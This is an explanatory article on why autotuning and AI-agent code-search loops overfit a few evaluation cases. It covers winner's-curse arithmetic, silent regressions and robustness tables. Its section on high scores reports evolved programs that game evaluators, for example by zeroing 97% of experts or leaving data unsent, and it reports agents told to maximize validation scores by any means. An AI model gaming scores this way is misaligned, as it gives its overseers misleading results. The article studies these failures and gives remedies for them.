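# Why optimizing against a few evaluated configurations yields brittle code, and how to prevent it

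## Autotuning, AI agents and the cases they are scored on

In autotuning, a program builds many versions of a routine, times each on the machine at hand, and keeps the fastest. Numerical libraries have relied on this since the late 1990s, and AI agents now apply much the same procedure to whole algorithms, rewriting the code between measurements. Both methods select the code that scores best on the cases someone chose to measure. When those cases are few, the selected code can score well and still be slow or broken on others.

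CLBlast, an open-source library of linear-algebra routines for GPUs and other parallel processors, picks the default settings for its most important routine, matrix multiplication, by timing a single shape. Three numbers define a shape: the height of the first matrix, the width of the second, and the dimension they share. CLBlast's tuner sets all three to 1024. Hochgraf and Pai (2025), in *A Few Fit Most*, a study of shipping several versions of one routine, ran the default on the Mali-G71, a phone GPU, and got less than 15% of the best known speed on four other shapes. One of them, 1024×1024×4096, differs from the tuned shape in only one dimension. A user who multiplies matrices of that shape waits more than six times as long as necessary and gets no error message.

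### Why engineers measure instead of calculating

Programmers call a small performance-critical routine of this sort a kernel. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts the result into rectangular tiles and assigns them to teams of threads called work-groups. With a bigger tile, the threads reuse each number they fetch from memory more often. But a bigger tile also takes up more registers and more of the small fast memory next to each core, and it means fewer tiles, which can leave compute units idle. In an example from *CLBlast* (Nugteren, 2017), a 32×32 multiplication with work-groups of 512 threads makes only two work-groups, so three of the five compute units on a GPU sit idle. Loop unrolling, which writes out several passes of a loop one after another, reduces bookkeeping but uses more registers and instruction space. The best tile size therefore depends on the unrolling, and both depend on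 register use, which varies with the chip and the compiler.

Although the best settings could in principle be worked out on paper, the people who built the first autotuners had more or less tried this and given up. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) describes ATLAS, a library that generates and times its own linear-algebra code. The paper reports that knowing the size of a processor's first-level cache is not enough to choose the best block size, because the choice depends on interlocking factors that "defy a priori understanding in the real world". It also describes how a compiler update changed which code was fastest. The first GNU C compiler for the UltraSPARC processor could address only 16 of the chip's 32 floating-point registers, so the fastest code used roughly 16. After a later release made the rest available,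 ATLAS selected different code for the same hardware.

In *FFTW*, Frigo and Johnson describe a library that times many ways of splitting a Fourier transform into smaller ones. For a transform of length 1024, the fastest split was 8×8×16 on an UltraSPARC and 32×32 on an Alpha. For length 32,768, the fastest plan was not the one with the fewest arithmetic operations. They had no theory that predicted the optimum, and a quarter of a century later there is still none for GPU kernels. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) tuned the attention kernel of a language model and inspected the machine code of all 450 versions the tuner tried for one model and one sequence length. Neither code length nor instruction variety made it obvious why version 67 was fastest.

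So engineers measure, which takes time. CLBlast's multiplication kernel had 14 tunable parameters when Nugteren described it. Each has at most four or five sensible values, but together they allow more than 100,000 valid combinations. The tuner tries every combination in a core set of about 500, then a random sample of the rest. Repeating that for every shape a user might bring would multiply the tuner's running time by the number of shapes, and Nugteren says the single default shape is there to limit that time.

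### Candidates and evaluation cases

The word "configuration" is confusing in this field because it has two meanings. When Ringlein and colleagues count up to 1,000 configurations per tensor shape, they mean settings of the kernel. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a cloud-scheduling program on configurations that differ in region, accelerator type and restart delay, so there the word means test conditions. A report of "500 configurations evaluated" could therefore mean 500 programs on one input or one program on 500 inputs. The second is good evidence that the program is robust, while the first is closer to a warning that the chosen program may be brittle.

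A *candidate* is a version of the code, or a setting of its parameters, that could be chosen. An *evaluation case* is a condition under which candidates run: an input size, a workload, a machine, or a combination of these. The *evaluator* is the program that runs a candidate on the evaluation cases and returns its score.

With C for the set of candidates, e₁ to eₙ for the evaluation cases, and s(c, e) for the score of candidate c on case e, a search that averages its scores looks for

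c* = the c in C that maximizes (1/n) · [s(c, e₁) + … + s(c, eₙ)].

For CLBlast's default, C contains at least several hundred candidates and n is 1. A case missing from the list doesn't affect which candidate wins. The winner may still do well on that case, but only to the extent that it resembles the measured ones.

Settings tuned for one size sometimes work well on others. Nugteren tuned the multiplication kernel separately for nine matrix sizes, then ran each winner on all nine. On an Intel laptop GPU, settings from the large sizes worked well on the small ones, but settings from the small sizes did badly on the large ones. On an AMD Radeon M370X, the wrong settings cut the speed to about half of what size-specific tuning reached. This ratio is the *fraction of best*, a candidate's speed on a case divided by the speed of the best known candidate on the same case. For the Mali-G71 shapes,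 it was under 0.15. The benefit of tuning for the exact size thus varies by device, and the single measurement at 1024 doesn't show how large it is on a given device.

FFTW mostly avoids the problem by tuning for the transform size the user specifies. The library times plans at that size, and the user then runs the fastest one on as many inputs of that size as needed. However, Frigo and Johnson's planner assumes that the best plan for a small transform is still the best when that transform occurs inside a larger one. They point out that this is false in principle, since the cache will be in a different state, but they tried planning with and without the assumption and found that the shortcut gave good results. Whaley and colleagues were stricter and asked that timers copy the real use of a routine as closely as possible, including emptying the cache first if the routine will normally start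 with an empty one. An evaluation case therefore includes the state of the machine as well as the size of the input.

### The loop that AI agents run

AI systems that optimize code work in rounds. A language model proposes a program, an evaluator scores it on a fixed set of cases, and high-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that follows its earlier FunSearch, needs a person to supply instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system draws earlier programs and prompts from its stores and passes them to a language model, which writes a modification. The system then compiles, scores and ranks the new code, and returns only top-ranking correct programs to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025)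 describes the evaluator as deterministic code that runs a program and assigns it a number. A typical search repeats this loop hundreds to thousands of times, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026).

Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve work the same way. Cheng and colleagues also count coding assistants like Claude Code and Cursor as examples, which seems right because a programmer who asks an assistant for a faster function, runs the benchmark and asks again is repeating the same loop manually.

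The loop is now used outside research labs. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026. Users supply the baseline algorithm and define how to score the candidates (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*), so they also choose the evaluation cases. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) ran over a thousand agents at once to search for GPU kernels and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited how far the search could scale. The pressure that led CLBlast to tune on a single shape presumably affects these searches too.

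All of this is autotuning, which has a set of candidates C, a way to score them, and a rule for what to try next. Language models have changed C. CLBlast's parameters are constants in a fixed piece of code, and Nugteren designed them so that changing them doesn't affect the program's correctness. With a language model, C can include almost any program that compiles, including programs that use a different algorithm.

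That is where the large gains come from. One task in Cheng and colleagues' study was to spread the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model (subnetworks of which only a few handle any given piece of text) evenly over a set of GPUs. An AI lab's proprietary code took 19.5 milliseconds to compute an assignment. An evolved program assigned the experts in a zigzag pattern, using a few array operations, and reached the same balance in 1.51 milliseconds. A search over tile sizes could not have found this program. But a larger C also contains many more programs that score well on the n cases for reasons that don't apply to other cases, and the search has no way to distinguish them from programs that score well for reasons that do.

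### Silent regressions

Prism, a program that assigns language models to GPUs, shows what can go wrong. The original is 45 lines long. It sorts the models by load and places each one on the GPU currently under the least pressure. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two evolved replacements that scored better on Prism's benchmark workloads. One was 456 lines long, while the other, from OpenEvolve, was 66 lines long and still looked like a simple greedy rule.

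The 66-line version has two faults. First, for each GPU it considers, it scans all the other GPUs, so with M models and G GPUs its work grows as M·G², while the original's grew as M·G. The benchmark score measured only how evenly the load was spread, so the search did not penalize the extra work. Second, the new rule multiplies a model's load by its size to decide which models to place first. This worked well on the benchmark workloads, but on a workload with many small, heavily used models it can put them in the wrong order and leave the most heavily loaded GPU more overloaded than the old rule would have.

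A case like this is a *silent regression*: the new version is worse than the old one, and no test or score reports it. Zhou and colleagues use the name "hidden weakness" and give exact conditions, which compare the old program P with the new program P′ on the same valid input. P′ has a weakness if there is an input on which

- P′ crashes or returns an invalid result and P does not;
- P′ takes more than F_t times as long as P;
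- P′ uses more than F_m times as much memory as P;
- P′ returns a solution of lower quality than P does.

The user sets the factors F_t and F_m because a scheduler that runs once a night can tolerate a much larger slowdown than one that runs on every request.

Regressions are measured against the old version, not the best possible one. CLBlast's slow shapes on the Mali-G71 are far below the best known speed, but they would count as regressions only if an earlier release had run them faster. Someone deciding whether to merge a change wants to know about regressions, while a library's author can use the fraction of best to see how much faster the code could run.

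### What can lie behind a high score

A candidate that beats all others on the evaluation cases may simply be good. If it does worse on other cases, this could have happened in three different ways.

*Honest specialization* means that code is fast for a stated range of cases, with no guarantee outside that range. An FFTW plan qualifies because it is made for one size, which the user requested. Some companies now pursue specialization on purpose. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), for example, describes an agent system that automatically generates and validates specialized kernels. CLBlast's default mostly qualifies as honest specialization too. The library's guide, *Tuning for better performance*, recommends running the tuners for rectangular matrices and describes a function that replaces the default settings while a program runs.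 But this advice reaches only people who read the guide. ArrayFire, another computing library, uses CLBlast as its standard OpenCL back end, and its users may never learn that the default was tuned for matrices of size 1024.

Prism's new rule is an example of *accidental fit*. The code doesn't restrict the rule to certain workloads, but it assumes that big models should go first, which happened to hold in the benchmark. The problem is hard to spot by reading the code, because the assumption is sensible and someone might have made it on purpose.

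*Deliberate special-casing* covers code that gets its score from the test itself. The crude form recognizes the test inputs and returns prepared answers. Others exploit a gap in the evaluator. On the expert-balancing task, Cheng and colleagues got a candidate that achieved excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. On a data-transfer task, a candidate cut costs by 90% by leaving some of the data unsent. "Deliberate" is a slightly awkward word for the output of a language model, and it is safer to apply it to the code than to any intention behind it: these programs contain a branch or an omission that makes sense only in view of how the evaluator computes the score. (Cheng and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They class hard-coding for narrow workloads as overfitting and reserve "reward hacking" for loopholes.)

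The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A specialized kernel needs a label and a check that sends other shapes to other code. Accidental fit calls for more varied evaluation cases. The remedy for special-casing depends on its form. Fresh inputs will expose a program that has memorized the old ones, but not one that exploits a loophole in the evaluator. If the evaluator measured only balance, a program that drops 97% of the experts would look well balanced on any workload. Cheng and colleagues stopped this by changing the evaluator to require at least one copy of every expert.

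## Why the winner on a few cases does worse on others

People who ship the winner of a search want it to do well on the cases their users will bring, but the search ranks candidates by their average over the evaluation cases. To compare the two, let x stand for a case from real use, with common cases more likely to come up than rare ones. Each candidate c then has two averages:

- the measured mean, m(c), which is that average over the n evaluation cases;
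- the real mean, r(c), which is the expected value of s(c, x) over real use.

The search picks the candidate c* with the highest m. Its *inflation* is m(c*) − r(c*), the amount by which its score exceeds its real mean. Inflation does harm only when it causes a candidate with a higher real mean to lose. If every score were 10 points too high, the right candidate would still win.

*Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) states that tuning assumes the cases used are a representative sample of those that matter in practice, even though they are usually not the same cases. The winner may still disappoint because it did well on the tuning cases by chance, gained speed on them by losing it on others, or is bad in some respect that nobody measured.

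### Lucky cases

Suppose a search tries 1,000 equally good candidates, each with a true mean of 50 points out of 100. Each candidate's score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of the other candidates. Over n random cases, the measured means scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 10/√n, which is 4.5 points for five cases. The search keeps the candidate with the highest measured mean.

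How far above 50 that one lies depends on the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. As a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), it is

a(K) = K · ∫ x · Φ(x)^(K−1) · φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Numerical integration gives about 3.24 for K = 1,000. The expected inflation is therefore 3.24 · 10/√n, or 14.5 points with 5 cases and 2.3 points with 200. With five cases, a 50-point program wins with a score of about 64.5.

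For smaller searches, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates a(K) up to K = 200, with 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The same calculation then gives these inflations, in points:

| Candidates tried | 1 case | 5 cases | 20 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32.4 | 14.5 | 7.2 | 2.3 |

Testing 100 times as many candidates only about doubles the inflation in the winner's score, but using four times as many cases halves it. So having five cases is a bigger problem than having 1,000 candidates.

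Luck can affect the result even when every timing is exact, because it comes from which cases were chosen. Timing noise adds further variance. If each of n cases is timed R times, the variance of the measured mean is (σ_case² + σ_time²/R)/n, where σ_case² is the variance between cases and σ_time² is the variance of a single timing. Repetition shrinks only the second term, so running the same five shapes a thousand times each doesn't reduce the case-to-case variation.

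The effect has several names. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) connects the winner's curse in auctions, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis and over-fitting in model selection. It cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

Real candidates have correlated errors, which reduces the inflation. Most are edits of one another, so a case that suits one tends to suit similar ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, split each candidate's error into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it can't affect which candidate wins. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, it falls by half, from 14.5 points to about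 7.2.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. In Hu and Tang's model, the genuine share is s²/(s² + e²) on average, where s is the standard deviation of true quality across candidates and e is the standard deviation of each candidate's own error. With both at 4.5 points, the best of 1,000 candidates would lead the average candidate by about 20 points. Half of that lead would be genuine, so choosing by score would still be worthwhile. Late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal, s is small and most of the lead is luck.

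Loops that keep a change whenever it scores better can also accept harmful changes. A change that makes the program worse by exactly one standard error of the measurement has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, its measured gain averages about half a standard error. If most proposals are harmful, the program can get worse with each accepted change while the log records a series of gains.

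Hu and Tang checked this on Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving arithmetic problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection items. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items that were not used in the search or selection. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on the instruction they would replace. With 16 selection items, the final score on those items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

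The reported gains reflected even less real improvement when the loop started from an already competent instruction. With 16 items, the loop reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. These experiments involved instructions rather than code, so the sizes of the effects may differ for code. The arithmetic should still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the candidates are.

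### How many cases a guarantee takes

The example assumed normal scores with a known spread, but a guarantee is possible without either. Suppose that every score lies between 0 and 1, as the fraction of best does, and that the cases are independent draws from real use. Then for K candidates fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

|m(c) − r(c)| ≤ √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ).

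*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the proof in two steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one candidate's measured mean is off by at least g is at most 2·exp(−2ng²). The chance that at least one of K candidates is off by that much is at most K times that bound. Setting this new bound equal to δ and solving for g gives the formula.

For K = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a gap of at most 0.05, the bound asks for about 2,100 cases. A million candidates would need about 3,500, since K enters only through its logarithm. With five cases and 1,000 candidates, the permitted gap is larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is much more demanding than the table above mainly because it must also cover scores that jump between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation can reach 50 points instead of 10. (The same reasoning works for a set of versions shipped together, with K counting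 the possible sets.)

K, the number of candidates tried, is easy to undercount. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who build prediction models often try out different ways of preparing the data manually, without realizing that this is also tuning. Similarly, a programmer who discards six drafts because of their benchmark results and then starts an automatic search has tried more candidates than the search log contains.

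The condition "fixed in advance" is a bigger obstacle, because in the loop that AI agents run, earlier scores influence the next candidate. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) counted the possible candidates in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. If each case is either passed or failed, the mean over n cases has n + 1 possible values, and each could lead the search to a different next candidate. By round k, up to (n + 1)^(k−1) candidates could have come up. With five cases and ten rounds, that is about ten million, although the search runs only ten. In the worst case, the error of an adaptive search grows like √(k/n), compared with √(log k/n) for k candidates fixed in advance.

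The problem has been milder in practice than this suggests. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Candidates this similar offer fewer separate chances for a lucky score. A bound that accounted for this similarity was a fourfold improvement on one that ignored it.

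Free-form code makes K enormous even before any adaptation. CLBlast's roughly 100,000 parameter combinations would need about 3,000 cases for a gap of 0.05. If the candidates are instead all strings of 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^2500 of them. Most would not compile, but if they all count as candidates, the bound requires more than a million cases for the same gap.

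This count treats a simple rule and a page of special cases alike. A better bound replaces K with the length of the program's description. Choose a binary code for describing programs before looking at any evaluation case, and make sure that no complete description is the beginning of another. If b(c) is the length of candidate c's description in bits, the numbers 2^(−b(c)) add up to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Each candidate can therefore have its own share of the permitted failure probability, δ · 2^(−b(c)), and the same two steps give

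|m(c) − r(c)| ≤ √( (b(c) · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 candidates, and the bound for a 10-bit description is again about 2,100 cases. For a 100-bit description, it is about 14,600. The bound no longer depends on how many longer programs the search might have produced.

Correctness tests need fewer cases. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that if a candidate makes no mistakes on n random cases, its chance of a mistake on a new one is at most (b(c) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. With b(c) = 100 bits, passing about 1,450 cases without a mistake would lower this bound to 5%. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) has a similar bound that groups programs by length.

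A program that stores answers to its test cases needs extra bits for each answer, while a general rule needs the same number of bits however many cases it handles. Description length can also be measured from the old program, counting only the bits needed to specify the change, provided nobody tuned the old program on the same cases. A one-line change then has a short description even if the whole program is long.

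In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether successful strategies are short. An AI agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a machine-learning model against a validation set, the data used to compare candidates. A second agent condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens. A third agent rebuilt the model from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set or the first agent's code. Across eight datasets, the rebuilt model matched or beat the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints, allowing a 5% margin.

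Then they provoked overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, even from 128 tokens.

In another version, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each model had improved on the best so far, and it did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores. With at most 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement, and this number replaces K in the bound. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound guarantees the seventh model's accuracy to within 4.7 percentage points.

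This is good evidence that agents can search for a long time without overfitting, but the smallest validation sets in the main experiments had 5,000 examples. The results aren't reassuring for anyone tuning a kernel on five shapes, because with five cases even a one-bit description permits a gap of 0.66.

### Speed taken from other cases

Suppose half of all calls to a routine bring large matrices and half bring small ones. Kernel A reaches 0.8 of the best speed on both. Kernel B reaches 1.0 on the large ones and 0.4 on the small ones, so its mean over all calls is 0.7, compared with 0.8 for A. Someone who measures only large matrices will choose B, and more careful timing will only make them more confident in that choice, because B is faster on everything they measured.

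CLBlast's tile sizes involve a trade-off of this kind, which can do more harm than luck alone. In the example of equally good candidates, the winner was overrated but no worse than the others. A search over tile sizes can instead move from A towards B one step at a time, because each step that makes the program faster on large matrices raises the score, even if it makes the program slower on small ones. The search can end with a program that is worse in real use than the one it started from.

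Randomly drawn cases would help. B beats A only if more than two thirds of the cases are large, and the chance of that falls from 50% with one case to 19% with five and 5% with 25. The bounds above cover trade-offs as well as luck, since they hold whatever makes m and r differ. But the bounds require cases drawn at random from real use. People tend to pick round numbers or sizes already in the benchmark, and 25 hand-picked large shapes are as misleading as one.

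Even a good sample doesn't remove the trade-off. In algorithm configuration, which tunes solvers for hard combinatorial problems, *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) gives two common reasons why a training set leads to over-tuning: it has too few instances, or it is so mixed that no single configuration (here, a candidate) does well on all of them. In a mixed set, more cases help the search find the best compromise, but there may still be no single kernel that matches both B's speed on large matrices and A's on small ones.

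### What nobody measured

The slow Prism program had a simpler problem, which was that its score left out running time. Even if m and r are equal, both are averages of the same incomplete score, so drawing more cases or drawing them at random doesn't fix the problem.

Memory use often goes unscored too. If two candidates tie on speed and one uses ten times as much memory, the search is equally likely to keep either. Over many rounds, unscored resource use will probably grow, because there are more ways to add work to a lean program than to remove it.

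A score can also include a quantity but measure it over too narrow a range. Say one program takes 50·N microseconds on an input of size N and another takes N² microseconds. At N = 40, the second is 20% quicker, taking 1,600 microseconds against 2,000. At N = 10,000, the second takes 100 seconds and the first takes half a second. A benchmark that stops at N = 40 will, even with accurate timings, select the program that is 200 times slower on the large input.

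Held-out cases from the same range as the training cases don't reveal how a configuration performs outside that range. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* describes a benchmark whose creators removed from the training set the instances that reference solvers could not finish in time, and used those hard instances as the test set. The paper judges the benchmark poorly suited to algorithm configuration. It is a bad design for tuning, but it does provide an *extrapolation test*, meaning a test outside the range used in the search. Such a test shows what happens on harder inputs, and a split within the range cannot replace it.

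Some searches fit a model to predict how untried settings will perform, and errors in that model can also lead to a bad choice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the predicted benefit of the chosen option is entirely illusory, even though the model is accurate on average, the data come from a randomized experiment, and one half of the data is used to choose the option and the other half to evaluate it. The optimizer picks an option from a region with little data, where the model is wrong but its errors barely affect its average accuracy.

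### How often more tuning makes things worse

*Over-tuning* is continued search that improves the score on the evaluation cases while performance on other cases gets worse. The most thorough count comes from machine learning, where programmers tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm such as its learning rate. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the idea an exact definition. At each step t of a search, the incumbent c*ₜ is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. With test(c) for the true error of setting c on new data,

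over-tuning at step t = test(c*ₜ) − the lowest test(c*ᵤ) among all incumbents up to step t.

Over-tuning is zero if the current incumbent has the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. To compare runs, Schneider and colleagues compute relative over-tuning, which divides over-tuning by the largest improvement any incumbent made over the first or default setting. If the true error starts at 0.30, falls to 0.20 and ends at 0.22, over-tuning is 0.02 and relative over-tuning is 0.2, so the search lost a fifth of its gain. A relative value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the starting one.

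Over-tuning is different from an inflated score. In one of the paper's examples, validation error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 while test error falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The gap between the two widens, but this isn't over-tuning, because the second setting also has lower test error. A search that over-tunes can still be worthwhile. In another example, a search ends with a test error of 0.22 after an earlier incumbent had reached 0.20. That search over-tuned, but its result is still far better than staying at 0.35 without searching.

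Schneider and colleagues applied the definition to seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test results. The runs used random search or a fixed grid, and each covered from about 30 to over 62,000 settings. About 60% of runs showed no over-tuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In roughly 10%, the final setting was worse than the default or the first one tried.

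These shares, including the 10%, exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test result by at least 0.001, because the relative measure is unstable for those runs. The shares are also averages, and the collections differed widely. One had almost no over-tuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% ended worse than they began.

To find out what raises the risk, they analyzed 14,400 runs from one collection, each with 500 random settings. A statistical model estimated how each factor changed the odds of any over-tuning with the others held fixed. Converted from its coefficients, the main effects were:

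| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| CatBoost, a flexible tree-based method, instead of a linear model | 5.0 |
| XGBoost, another tree-based method, instead of a linear model | 3.8 |
| Ranking quality (ROC AUC) instead of accuracy as the score | 2.1 |
| Five rounds of five-fold cross-validation instead of one train/validation split | 0.62 |
| 5,000 observations instead of 500 | 0.53 |

More data and repeated validation lowered the risk of over-tuning, consistent with the calculation for lucky cases. Longer searches raised it, but the effect levelled off before all 500 settings had been tried. Over-tuning was more common but milder when settings were chosen by ranking quality rather than accuracy. Two optimizers that use past results to choose the next setting also over-tuned slightly more often than random search, but lost less when they did. Schneider and colleagues call the analysis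 exploratory, and with so many data points even tiny effects are statistically significant.

For code, the 10% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Validation and test data in these studies generally came from the same source, so the runs mostly show the effect of luck. A kernel tuned on a few hand-picked shapes can also do worse on others because of trade-offs between shapes and because some ranges were never measured. No comparable count exists for such kernels.

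Long searches can keep improving results when programs are scored consistently. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents on machine-learning competitions for up to 72 hours. When the agents scored their own programs on data splits that could change from one program to the next, results on the test data peaked early and then declined. When programs were scored on one fixed set of examples whose answers the agents could not see, test results kept improving and were about 18 percentile points higher after 72 hours than with self-scoring. Choosing the final program on a separate set instead of the search set made little difference, which suggests that the decline came from inconsistent scoring, not memorized data.

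## Measuring how much the best choice depends on the input and the machine

Narrow tuning hurts performance much more on some problems than on others. One combination of compiler flags can perform close to the best on a thousand different inputs. However, a matrix-multiplication setting chosen on one manufacturer's GPUs can run at less than a tenth of the best speed on another's. Before starting a long search, an engineer can find out which kind of problem they have by timing a modest number of candidates on a variety of inputs or machines.

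Tuning time grows more slowly than the number of input shapes measured if each candidate can be compiled once and run on all of them. When Ringlein and colleagues tuned their attention kernel, compiling took about 80% of the time and running took the rest. With that split, measuring five shapes instead of one would take about 0.8 + 5 · 0.2 = 1.8 times as long, assuming each shape takes equally long to run.

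### A table of fractions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick cases that differ as much as those in real use: small and large inputs, square and elongated shapes, and each type of machine that will run the code.
2. Pick candidates: the current default, the winners of short searches on single cases, and a random sample of others.
3. Run every candidate on every case, check its output, and enter its fraction of best (its speed relative to the fastest candidate on that case), or 0 if it fails.
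4. Work out each candidate's mean and minimum, and count how many different candidates win at least one case.

Here is a table with invented numbers for three candidates and four input sizes:

| Candidate | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

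Someone who tunes on size 1 gets A, which is more than six times slower than the fastest option on size 4. B is the best single choice, although it isn't the fastest on any size.

The table shows two losses. The first is the 0.23 difference between the means of A and B, which comes from tuning on one size. A better set of cases would avoid it. The second is the 0.13 difference between B's mean and a perfect 1.00, which comes from shipping only one of the three candidates. No choice of cases can recover that loss, but a program that used A for the two small sizes and C for the two large ones would recover all of it.

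The number of winners is the least reliable of the three summaries, because timing noise can swap two candidates within 1% of each other and because the count leaves out B, which wins no case. B also shows why the candidates should include more than the winners of single-case searches. With only A and C in the table, C would look like the best compromise, with a mean of 0.70.

Each fraction also depends on the fastest candidate in its column. If every candidate is far from the real optimum, all the fractions come out too high. Some kernels need a much larger random sample than others. *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* (2023) drew random settings for seven GPU kernels. For two of them, about 10 draws were enough to reach 90% of the best speed. Two others took around 100, while matrix multiplication and convolution took hundreds. Expert guesses can't reliably replace a large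 sample. *Portable to Efficient* (2026) tuned kernels written in the Julia language on seven types of GPU from four manufacturers. The best setting from a wide search beat the expert's choice on all but one type.

A single low fraction shows that a candidate is brittle, but high fractions are weaker evidence that it is robust because they cover only the cases in the table.

### Large losses between shapes

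SYCL is a framework for writing GPU code in C++. Its libraries ship compiled kernels, so each extra setting makes a library bigger. To find out how many settings a library needs, Lawson (2020), in *Performance portability through machine learning guided kernel selection in SYCL libraries*, timed one matrix-multiplication kernel with each of 640 settings on 300 matrix sizes from three image-recognition networks. On an AMD R9 Nano GPU, no setting was fastest for more than 39 of the 300 sizes. The number of settings that were fastest for at least one size was 80 on that GPU and 68 on an Intel CPU.

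For a fairly square multiplication (512×784 by 784×512), the fastest setting on the GPU reached 3.16 teraflops, or trillion operations per second. The same setting fell below 1.4 teraflops on a more elongated one (512×4608 by 4608×784). Part of that drop came from the shape itself, since only three of the 640 settings exceeded 2 teraflops on the elongated matrices. The setting's fraction of best, which corrects for this, is somewhat less than 0.7. Those three settings also exceeded 3 teraflops on the square matrices, so each, like B in the invented table, was slightly slower than the winner on one shape and much faster on the other.

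Far fewer than the 80 winning settings can be enough to get close to the best speed. Lawson selected small sets of settings using part of the table and tested them on matrix sizes held back from the selection. Taking the four most frequent winners worked badly because three of them had identical tile sizes and the fourth was similar. Lawson did better by grouping matrix sizes on which the same settings did well and taking the best setting for each group. As few as four settings chosen this way could reach over 90% of the best speed.

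That figure assumes the library always picks the right setting from the set. Lawson used a decision tree for this, essentially a series of if-statements about the matrix dimensions. With six settings on the GPU, perfect choices would have reached 94.6% of the best speed, and the best tree reached 90.6%. With 15 settings, perfect choices would have reached 96.9%, but the best tree reached only 85.6%, apparently because it didn't reliably distinguish sizes that needed different settings.

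Lawson also retuned CLBlast for four devices and timed a complete image-recognition network, VGG16. Retuning didn't help on the R9 Nano, and on the other devices it often made the network slower. Lawson says the likely reason is that CLBlast's tuner measured single square matrices, whereas the network multiplied batches of 16 matrices that ranged from 12544×64 to 512×512.

### Large losses between machines

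Changing the machine can matter as much as changing the shape. Lurati, Heldens and colleagues (2024), in *Bringing Auto-tuning to HIP*, tuned four kernels on two AMD and two Nvidia GPUs: matrix multiplication, image convolution, a heat simulation called hotspot, and dedispersion, which corrects radio-telescope signals. For each group of GPUs, they looked for the setting with the highest harmonic mean of its fractions f₁ to fₙ,

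n / (1/f₁ + … + 1/fₙ).

One low fraction sharply lowers the harmonic mean. Candidate A from the invented table has an ordinary mean of 0.64 but a harmonic mean of 0.36.

Averaged over the four kernels, the results were lopsided:

| Setting chosen for | Fraction of best on Nvidia | Fraction of best on AMD |
|---|---|---|
| The two Nvidia GPUs | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| The two AMD GPUs | 0.81 | 0.97 |

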